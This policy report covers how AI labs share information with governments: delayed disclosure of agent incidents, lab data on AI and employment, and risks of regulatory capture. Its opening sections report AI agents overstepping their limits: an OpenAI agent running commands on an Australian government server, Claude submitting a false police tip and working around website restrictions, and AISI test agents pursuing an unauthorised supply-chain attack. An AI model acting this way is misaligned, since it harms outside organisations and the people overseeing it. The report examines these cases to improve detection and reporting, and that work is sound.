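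| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company said the agent was using an internal-only model in training, without the safeguards on its public products. On 29 September OpenAI apologised for the incident and its response to it.

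OpenAI first notified Australia by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and how a model had used it to run instructions on the server, read parts of internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email was fairly candid, but Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to be involved and that Australia's signals intelligence agency was helping to investigate (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (Associated Press, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable but said the impact was relatively minor because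 the data were aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026).

Marles also said the system had not been "in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with an agent running instructions on the server. Albanese had said only that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network. Governments, like labs, have reasons to play down a security failure, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

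### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* described the case in October 2026. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

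Anthropic gave its explanation on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

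### Why were the reports late?

Weak detection explains much of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. It had to search billions of past runs, so it evidently had no alarm for an agent breaking into a government server. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access suggests that it did not trust its own monitoring either. In the Philadelphia case, however, the public dates do not show how much of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

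The time needed to detect the Medicare incident can't explain why at least 29 days passed between OpenAI's record of it and the company's email. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, and with so many runs to review, it may have had other incidents to sort through. But a security team that knew its agent had entered a foreign government's system could have sent a short warning within a day or two and the details later.

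Weak reporting duties probably contributed. A 15-day deadline like California's would have required a report by 27 August. But California's law is aimed at catastrophic risks, so a breach that exposed only aggregated statistics would probably fall outside it. An Australian taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal and whether current laws are adequate, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A deadline would be most useful if it ran from discovery and covered unauthorised access even when the harm was small.

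Reluctance is the hardest explanation to test. The labs say they promptly told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography, a finding that shows how capable their models are, while OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about an embarrassing breach. This is what we would expect if labs prefer to share impressive news. But OpenAI also had closer contacts in the US government, and the cryptographic weaknesses were far more dangerous, which could also explain the difference. The email was also frank, which is evidence against a deliberate cover-up. The evidence is consistent with reluctance but doesn't establish it. The best way to find out would be to read OpenAI's internal messages from 12 August to 10 September.

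Commercial motives cannot fully explain why agents get out of control, because it has also happened at AISI, which has no model to sell. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets software or suppliers that other organisations depend on. Governments that get early access to models therefore also take on some of the labs' problems with containing them.

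OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, and a closer relationship with Australia would not have changed that. It might have shortened the next 29 days, if someone at OpenAI had felt able to call an official they knew before having all the facts. It would almost certainly have shortened the nine days the news took to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, though an agreed emergency contact on each side would have been enough for that.

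## What does informing governments about jobs and the economy involve?

A lab that finds a software flaw can describe it fully to officials, but it has only part of the information needed to show how AI affects employment. It sees the work people give its models but not its customers' payrolls. Governments have payroll data but don't see that work. Keith Sonderling, the acting US labour secretary, admitted in August 2026 that "the government does not have the data", according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*.

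### What each side can see

A lab can record the requests its models receive. From these it can work out which tasks people bring, how the mix changes from week to week, and whether users hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. It can also distinguish requests that people type into a chat window from those sent by a company's own software. Requests sent by software are sometimes a sign that nobody does the task by hand any more. But the lab usually doesn't know the user's occupation. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula might come from an accountant, a student or a café owner.

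Governments have only partial data on people's occupations. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, records unemployed people's previous job and industry. A second monthly survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, counts openings, hires and departures but doesn't break them down by occupation. The wage records that employers file also leave out occupations. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank asked Congress to add them at a Senate hearing in July 2026. Fewer people now answer the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys, which makes its figures less precise. The standard figures also don't show whether a job disappeared because of AI.

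Nine senators from both parties had complained about this in a letter from the U.S. Senate on 5 March 2026. They wrote that federal statistics on AI lag well behind private data, and asked for three changes:

- questions on AI and on specific tasks in the Current Population Survey
- the occupation and pay of everyone hired or leaving in JOLTS, with a count of the hires, job postings and layoffs that employers relate to AI
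- a new generation of young people in the long-running survey that follows Americans through their lives.

The Labor Department said it was reviewing the letter, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate coalition calls for data about AI impact on labor market*. Adding occupations to JOLTS looks like the most useful of these changes, because employers know whom they hired. Whether AI caused a layoff is a matter of opinion, and employers may have reasons to slant their answers. Tracking a new generation of young people would take years to show a trend.

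### Displacement or a weak economy?

Suppose unemployment rises among office workers in the same months that a lab sees a surge in the use of its AI for office tasks. AI may have displaced the workers, or a fall in sales could have caused both changes, if firms cut staff to save money and bought AI to cover some of the work. Neither the lab's figures nor the government's would show which explanation is right, and simply comparing them would not either.

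Economists usually deal with this by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't. A recession should hurt both groups, while displacement by AI should mostly hurt the first. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is

effect of AI ≈ (change in unemployment for exposed workers) − (change for unexposed workers)

If unemployment rose by 0.6 points among exposed workers (from 3.0% to 3.6%) and by 0.5 points among the others (from 5.0% to 5.5%), only the 0.1-point difference would count as a possible effect of AI.

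This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, which isn't always true. During the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the workers least exposed to AI, because more of them had to work in person. A similar downturn could hide real displacement of office workers. A slump confined to the software industry would look like displacement.

The comparison requires knowing which jobs are exposed to AI, and the labs have data that could help identify them. Someone has to match millions of conversations to a standard list of tasks, and the tasks to occupations. The data should cover all the major labs, since people use different models for different work. The comparison also needs a group that AI has barely affected, which will get harder to find as adoption spreads.

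Privacy is the most awkward condition to meet. The best evidence would come from following individual firms, and Palagashvili suggested linking businesses' answers about AI to their hiring and wages. A lab could report how much each firm uses its model and for what, which would be much better information than a survey answer. But its contracts with customers may forbid this, and few customers would want a rival or a regulator to see the data. Statistical agencies already match confidential records about firms and publish only totals, and they could do the same with labs' data if labs and their customers agreed.

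### How Anthropic measures exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) is the most developed attempt to join the two kinds of data, and it came out on the same day as the senators' letter. It introduces a measure called observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory work for Anthropic, and they thank four outside economists for comments.

They began with an older measure of what AI could do in theory. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) had scored tasks by whether a language model could at least double the speed of the work. A task scores 1 if the model can do so alone, 0.5 if it needs extra software, and 0 if it can't. Actual use falls well short of what is possible in theory, though. Authorising drug refills scores 1, for example, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Laws, software requirements and the need for a person to check the result can all limit AI's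 use for a task.

Observed exposure counts a task only if AI could in theory speed it up and Claude's traffic includes enough work-related use for that task. Tasks that users fully automate get full weight, and those in which a person works with the model get half. The economists then average these weights for each occupation according to the share of working time each task takes, using a US government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations.

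An invented office clerk shows how this works:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use seen in Claude traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from forms | 40% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Answering customers' emails | 30% | 1 | Clerk and model together | 0.5 |
| Reconciling accounts in a company database | 20% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Greeting visitors | 10% | 0 | None | 0 |

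The clerk's theoretical exposure is 0.4 + 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. Observed exposure is 0.4 + (0.3 × 0.5), or 55%. If the employer later automates the emails completely, observed exposure rises to 70% while theoretical exposure stays at 80%. The new measure is appealing because it changes when people's working habits change.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. Computer and mathematical occupations as a whole have an observed exposure of 33%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have no observed exposure.

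The programmers' 75% describes how AI is used in their work, not the share of programmers it could replace. The same figure could fit two very different jobs. Users might automate three quarters of the work and do the rest without AI, or they might use AI for every task, automating half of the work and sharing the other half with the model. Averages can also mislead because the last few tasks may matter most. The clerk who greets visitors might keep the job until AI takes over that task too, and Anthropic's economists cite research suggesting that some jobs work this way.

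The measure is also limited because it draws on Claude alone. Programmers use Claude heavily, which probably pushes them up the list, while an occupation whose workers prefer ChatGPT will look less exposed than it is. OpenAI has comparable data, but its *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that more than 70% of messages on consumer accounts were unrelated to work. A measure built on those accounts would have to discard most of the messages, and might rank occupations quite differently.

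BLS projections give observed exposure some independent support. For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, its projected employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. On that pattern, employment of programmers, who have 75% exposure, would grow 4.5 points less than employment in an occupation with no exposure. The theoretical measure alone shows no such relationship. The support is mild at best, because Anthropic's economists also point out that official growth forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends.

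### What has happened to employment so far

Anthropic's economists compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

That finding doesn't rule out smaller effects. The economists estimate that their method would detect a gap of about 1 percentage point. A quarter of the US labour force of around 170 million is some 42 million people, and 1% of that is more than 400,000. The method could easily miss job losses below that level. It would also miss AI's effect if AI raised unemployment equally for everyone. It can exclude a white-collar slump on the scale of the 2007–2009 recession, which would have doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%.

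Younger workers are the exception. About 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an occupation with no exposure each month, and that rate has been stable. From 2024, their rate of entry into the most exposed occupations fell below that. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% below its 2022 level. The economists call this fall "just barely statistically significant", and they found no such fall among people over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken other jobs or returned to education.

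Independent research found a larger effect in the same direction. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16% among workers aged 22 to 25, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. ADP's records are separate from the government's survey, so their agreement is some evidence that the effect is real. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab, looked for unusual changes in the mix of occupations across the whole economy and found little. These results are compatible because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce.

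The cause is much less certain than the slowdown. Palagashvili told senators that hiring of young people in these fields may have begun to slow before the main generative AI models came out. If so, AI can't have started the slowdown, though it may have made it worse.

Newer figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which counts the reasons companies give when they announce job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 companies had cited AI for 142,393 cuts that year, 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025. The employers citing AI now included insurers and consumer goods companies as well as technology firms.

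Even if AI caused all those cuts, they would be hard to see in the survey. If everyone affected had come from the most exposed quarter of workers and was still out of work, that group's unemployment rate would have risen by about a third of a percentage point. So the Challenger count does not contradict Anthropic's finding. It also does not confirm that AI is displacing people on this scale, because a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made its staff unnecessary.

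Employers also give different answers depending on who asks. Since 2025, New York has required companies to disclose whether AI played a part in the mass layoffs they report to the state. No notice cited AI in the first year, while employers nationally cited it for a fifth of their cuts. This gap more likely reflects the different risks of making a claim in a press release and making it to a regulator than a complete absence of AI-related layoffs in New York.

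All of Anthropic's unemployment evidence also predates most of 2026. AI models have improved a lot since March, so the same method might now find an effect that it didn't find then. The economists plan to repeat the analysis, and the new results will probably be more useful to officials than the first.

### Productivity, adoption and forecasts

Officials who set interest rates or taxes need to know more than how many jobs AI has displaced. A lab can help with some of their questions much more than others.

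| Question | What a lab can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| How many people and firms use AI? | Its own customers, in detail | Rivals' customers, and firms that use none |
| Does AI make work more productive? | How people do a task with its model | Whether the time saved turns into output |
| Who gains? | Which customers use it most | Wages, prices and profits elsewhere |
| How many jobs will go? | What its next models can do | How fast employers will change, and where workers will go |

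A lab is best placed to know about the adoption of its own products. The US Census Bureau has added questions on AI to its business surveys, which also reach firms that aren't customers of any lab, so lab data and the surveys complement each other fairly well.

OpenAI has reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is 8–12.5% of an eight-hour day, but output may rise by less, because workers may spend some of the saved time checking the model's answers or doing things their employer doesn't value. Government figures on output and hours would eventually include any productivity gain, but mixed with the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

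It is even harder for a lab to determine how the gains are distributed. Before ChatGPT's release, the quarter of workers most exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. AI may therefore widen inequality if it raises exposed workers' pay. If it replaces them, inequality among workers may narrow while profits go to the owners of the firms. A lab can't tell which of these is happening from usage data alone.

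Forecasts of job losses receive the most attention, but AI labs are poorly placed to make them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has said that experts project unemployment of up to 10–20% within five years because of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same range in 2025. Amodei may well know better than almost anyone what AI will be able to do, but forecasting unemployment also requires predicting how quickly firms will reorganise, what customers will want and which new jobs will appear. Running a lab gives him no special knowledge of these. Anthropic's economists cite a well-known study that classed roughly a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, and note that most of those jobs kept growing over the following decade.

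The forecast could still be right, since AI may spread faster than offshoring did. Officials would do best to take the lab's account of coming capabilities seriously and ask labour economists how those capabilities might affect jobs. Reassuring forecasts call for the same caution. Sonderling expects AI to assist workers and create new jobs, but he has also said that his department lacks the data.

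### The Labor Department's agreements

In April 2026 the Labor Department was preparing an AI Workforce Hub, a public website that would combine government and private data. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported that the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, hoped the site would become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work". He said many of the companies involved had never before shared such data with the public or the federal government.

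By July the hub had 41 founding partners that had promised data and insights, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub*. The partners include AI developers such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the recruitment sites Indeed and LinkedIn, the personnel software companies Workday and UKG, and big employers such as Walmart. In principle this is the mixture that researchers need, because OpenAI could show which tasks people automate and Workday's customers could show whom they stopped hiring.

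Anthropic and xAI are not on the list. Anthropic's absence matters because the department would miss a large part of the coding work people give to AI. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, which may or may not be the reason. It still publishes usage data that the department can read.

In August, Sonderling said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, and he named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. The companies are to help the department understand how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to develop. The data will supplement official statistics, and he promised to publish the findings.

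Neither his remarks nor the hub's page specifies what each company will share, in how much detail or how often. It is also unclear whether a company can stop sharing when it likes or comment on the findings before publication. These terms matter more than the number of partners. A quarterly table of usage by occupation and state would let economists repeat Anthropic's analysis with several labs' data at once. Under a loosely worded memorandum, companies could instead provide only a slide deck of encouraging trends, which would be worth very little.

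The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*, a business research group's analysis of the plan, warns of selection bias because the companies that volunteer may not resemble the rest of the economy, and those with the most sensitive job losses may decline to take part. The department also has its own view, given Sonderling's doubts about widespread job losses. Publishing the underlying totals along with the department's interpretation would let others check both the companies and the officials.

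### Voluntary data or compulsory reports?

Congress has two main bills on the subject, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, is a sponsor of both. One would ask labs and their business customers for usage data. The other would require employers to report what happened to jobs.

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced with the Republican Ted Budd on 30 April, would let AI companies send the Labor Department aggregate data on how people use their systems. The data could cover broad types of task, places, age groups and changes over time. The department would publish combined figures and report to Congress every year. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have endorsed the bill, according to Warner's office (2026), and so has Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the ADP study.

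The protections for companies are strong enough to make the data much less useful:

- Companies may not submit figures about particular employers, so nobody could link a firm's use of AI to its hiring.
- The department may not attribute published data to a company, which would prevent outsiders from comparing one lab's figures with another's.
- All data must be at least 91 days old when submitted. Speed is one of the main advantages that labs' data have over official statistics, and this would give most of it away.
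- Federal agencies may not draw an "adverse inference" about a company that stays out.

The last of these would forbid assuming that a company that doesn't report has something to hide, and in theory that assumption is what makes voluntary disclosure work. A fair argument for it is that a small developer may not take part because it lacks staff. But it would also protect a large lab that stopped reporting in the year its customers began to automate whole departments.

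The bill's opening findings also state that AI is at present affecting work mostly by changing tasks and skills, rather than through "the wholesale elimination of occupations". That may be true, but it is odd for Congress to declare it in a bill whose purpose is to find out how AI is affecting work.

Warner's other U.S. Senate bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), with Hawley, would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining that are substantially due to AI. The Labor Department would publish a summary and the underlying data on the BLS website. FedScoop reported that officials could also write rules to cover some privately held firms.

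Hawley and Warner introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unless it passes the bill before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

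A legal duty would deal with companies that decline to take part, but it would not make it easier to decide which job cuts AI caused. The Conference Board points out that AI may be the main cause of a cut, one cause among several, or just part of a wider reorganisation. New York's blank notices suggest that employers leave an unclear question unanswered. It might be better to ask which tasks a company automated in the quarter and how many people did them before, since a manager could answer that without working out what caused the job cuts.

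The two bills would also leave economists unable to link AI use to job changes at individual employers. Labs would report use without naming employers, and employers would report job changes without describing their use of AI, so economists could join the two sets of figures only by region or broad type of work.

States are already trying some of this. From July 2027, California's SB 951, signed in September 2026, will require employers to say when AI is responsible for a mass layoff and require the state to publish quarterly totals. The state had already launched a public tracker of AI-related job losses, built with the University of California (Meberg, 2026, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI*). Connecticut's disclosure rules took effect in October 2026. If these states define an AI-related layoff more precisely than New York has, their figures will show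 whether its definition was the problem.

### OpenAI's economists

Voluntary sharing also depends on what a lab lets its own researchers publish. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing economic research with negative findings, such as studies of the jobs AI might replace. Wired's sources said at least two members of the economic research team had left.

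One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He had co-authored the company's research on how people use ChatGPT (METR, *Tom Cunningham*), so he was in a good position to judge. He now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

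OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. In a message to staff, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes.

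Kwon's position is easy to defend in general, because a company that finds a problem with its product ought to act on it as well as write a paper. But it is worrying as a rule for publication. A company may have no remedy to offer for job losses, and the rule could then delay findings about them indefinitely.

The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI suppressed anything, because several of the sources were anonymous and nobody has named a finished study that the company refused to release. Chatterji's place in the company is more revealing. He answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An economist in that position might drop a subject without being told to, because he knows that his manager's job is to make policymakers think well of the company.

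Officials would find it hard to tell from outside whether a lab was suppressing results. OpenAI published the finding that AI saves workers time. The public record would be the same whether it had also looked for job losses and found none, never looked, or found some and kept quiet. Anthropic's publication of its result on young workers is somewhat reassuring by comparison, since the finding was unwelcome. But Anthropic's chief executive has warned loudly about white-collar jobs, so evidence of early trouble was less unwelcome there than it would have been at OpenAI.

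### Who pays for the evidence?

Much of the evidence about AI and work comes from data that companies own. A lab that employs its own economists can choose the questions and timing of their research, but it gives up some of that control when it supports outside researchers. OpenAI brings in university economists part-time, lets them lead their own projects and supports independent research. Anthropic has offered grants to outside researchers. Both programmes probably produce research that would not otherwise exist, but economists who will need more data from a company still have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

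A lab that funds research may also lobby on the same subject. Anthropic measures AI's effect on jobs, pays others to study it, and has asked Congress and the states to overhaul unemployment insurance to prepare for it. Each of these is reasonable, and officials may welcome all three. But together they mean that one company helps to cause the problem, measure it and propose the response, which is how a regulated industry can come to control the facts that officials rely on.

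Public funding would reduce this dependence. Most of the senators' requests need only a budget for the BLS and the Census Bureau, not cooperation from labs. Those agencies could also hold the labs' usage data and give access to economists whom the labs didn't choose.

Labs could make their research easier to believe with almost no effort or expense. Medical researchers register a trial before it begins so that others will notice if the results never appear. If OpenAI and Anthropic announced each study of jobs before seeing the results, officials would at least know which findings had not been published.

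## How can a close relationship lead to regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when public rules or decisions are steered toward the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public's. A high-trust relationship does not make capture inevitable, but it gives an industry more ways to achieve it. An official who relies on a lab for facts, admires its researchers and might one day work there can come to favour its interests without noticing. This can happen without lies or bribes, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that capture need not be corrupt.

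### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler, who gave the theory of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971, wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him alongside a later and much broader definition by Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition covers almost all successful lobbying, whether or not it harms the public.

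*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a higher standard. Someone who alleges capture should be able to show:

1. what the public interest is, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it
2. that policy moved away from that interest and toward what the industry wanted
3. that the industry sought this shift, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

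Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence makes regulation worse for the public. A bad rule that officials devised without industry's help therefore isn't capture, and neither is a good rule that labs lobbied for. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it should be. Stigler mostly worried about incumbents using strict rules to keep out competitors, but an industry can also capture a regulator to be regulated less.

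People disagree even about what the public interest in AI is. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews in which policy experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The same light rule may therefore look like good policy to someone who cares most about innovation and like regulatory capture to someone who cares most about safety.

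### Dependence on the labs' facts

Officials can respond only to problems they know about, so a lab that decides what to measure also influences what they worry about. This is information capture, in which a lab gains influence by controlling the facts, measures and expertise officials depend on. It can happen even when every figure is accurate. If a lab sends an agency monthly statistics on how often its model refuses to help build weapons, their meetings will probably be about refusals, and surveillance or layoffs may never come up.

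Companies can also supply the template for regulation. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House announced voluntary commitments by AI companies. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Later events partly support this, since California and the EU both now rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. Legislators may simply have thought the idea was good, and Wei and colleagues stress that self-regulation can be beneficial. But relying on these frameworks left each company to say how much risk it would accept, and few have done so clearly.

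A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds" because they have more statistics than their opponents and can easily produce new ones. Trade unions and consumer groups also have little to add to a dispute about how to score a benchmark. Companies can withhold facts too. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about its earlier models, and the dispute over its research on job losses also raises the concern that it withholds information.

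### Respect and shared outlook

James Kwak's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book describes "cultural capture" in financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Regulators are more likely to accept a view if it comes from people they admire, know socially, or see as similar to themselves. They may sincerely believe that the argument persuaded them, which makes this influence hard to detect or prohibit.

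Status is the part of Kwak's account that best fits AI so far. It came up in seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert said that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another described executives who dismiss outside critics as out of date and say that only "the builders" understand AI. A photograph published by the Center for American Progress shows Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sitting beside President Trump at a G7 meeting in France in June 2026. Few regulated companies get that kind of access, though having it does not show that they influenced policy.

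None of the experts said that officials identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the sample included one congressional staffer and one former staffer but nobody from a testing agency, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the joint work between agencies and labs.

Testing agencies may be the most exposed to capture, because their researchers often have the same training and worries as the labs' safety teams and spend weeks studying the same models. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that when regulators and companies recruit from the same pool of people, they can fall into group-think about the risks. Testers are probably more likely to share their friends' blind spots than to hide a flaw for them. If both groups entered the field to prevent catastrophes, they might agree too readily that fraud or discrimination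 is somebody else's job.

### Free help for allies

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them because legislators have far too little time to pursue all their aims. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence lets an ally do more about a shared aim, without changing anyone's mind.

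Suppose a senator equally likes two AI bills, one to fund public testing of models and one to override state AI laws. Each bill needs 60 hours of work, and her aide has only 60 hours. If a lab does 40 hours of the work on the second bill, the aide can finish it in 20 hours, but the remaining 40 are not enough for the first. The lab's help has then affected which bill gets written, even though the senator's opinions haven't changed and everything the lab wrote may be true.

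OpenAI's blueprint for federal law is help of this kind, since a sympathetic office can take proposals from it instead of starting from nothing. Companies have also helped to pay for technical staff in Congress. Such staff can prevent badly designed rules, but the former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. Whether this serves the public depends on how good those more extreme proposals were.

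This kind of help makes capture difficult to prove. When a lab's wording appears in a bill, the lab may have persuaded the sponsor, or it may have supplied text to a sponsor who already agreed with it.

### Staff who change sides

Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. After leaving the government in early 2025, she joined Anthropic. There is no public evidence that she favoured Anthropic while in office, and the institute announced similar terms for both companies. But moves like hers worry people because an official who may want a job at a lab has a reason not to antagonise it, and a former official can tell a new employer how the agency's staff think and whom to call.

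A French case is more troubling. Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, was known as a critic of the technology industry. He later became a co-founder and adviser of the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements, according to two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

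The experts disagreed about how much this matters. Some saw no major problem yet, but one expected staff movement to approach the scale seen in the defence industry once a company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets one line of law.

People also move from labs into government, and governments often want them to. An agency that refused to hire anyone from a lab would struggle to find people who have trained a frontier model. Long bans on taking industry jobs after leaving government would also deter some of them from joining. The risk is greatest when an official handles a company's case and then goes to work for that company. This is a much smaller group than everyone who has worked in both labs and government.

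### Lobbying and election spending

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. In the same year, industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered. Anthropic and OpenAI set records for their own lobbying in early 2026. These figures measure access, which doesn't guarantee that industry will win the argument, but lawmakers who hear mostly from industry will know its arguments much better than anyone else's.

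Election spending has grown too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose companies include the lab xAI, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped found a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

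On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was donating $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These were early commitments for the 2026 midterm elections, so total spending was probably higher.

Political money can influence officials before anyone spends it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may never introduce a bill, which leaves no vote to study.

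The same company both discloses technical information to officials and lobbies them, though a trusting relationship is supposed to keep the two separate. Officials who depend on the company's warnings about security may hesitate to offend it over preemption.

### What the research shows

The study by Wei and colleagues is useful because so much influence happens in private. The researchers, from RAND and Harvard, conducted 17 anonymous interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each 40 to 60 minutes long. They showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and information management, which includes withholding facts, in nine.

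These counts show how many experts considered each influence important, not how strong it is. The table may have prompted some answers. The researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy was already captured, even though the group included no lab employees, who might have defended the industry. They mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all.

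Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, looked for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The first 25 articles were a random sample from a set the researchers had already collected because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people coded each article and settled their differences by discussion.

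| | The researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of a mechanism | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention staff changing sides | 24% | 5% |

The gap between the columns shows how much the results depend on which articles one reads. The coders also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They resolved these disagreements through discussion, but another team might have resolved them differently.

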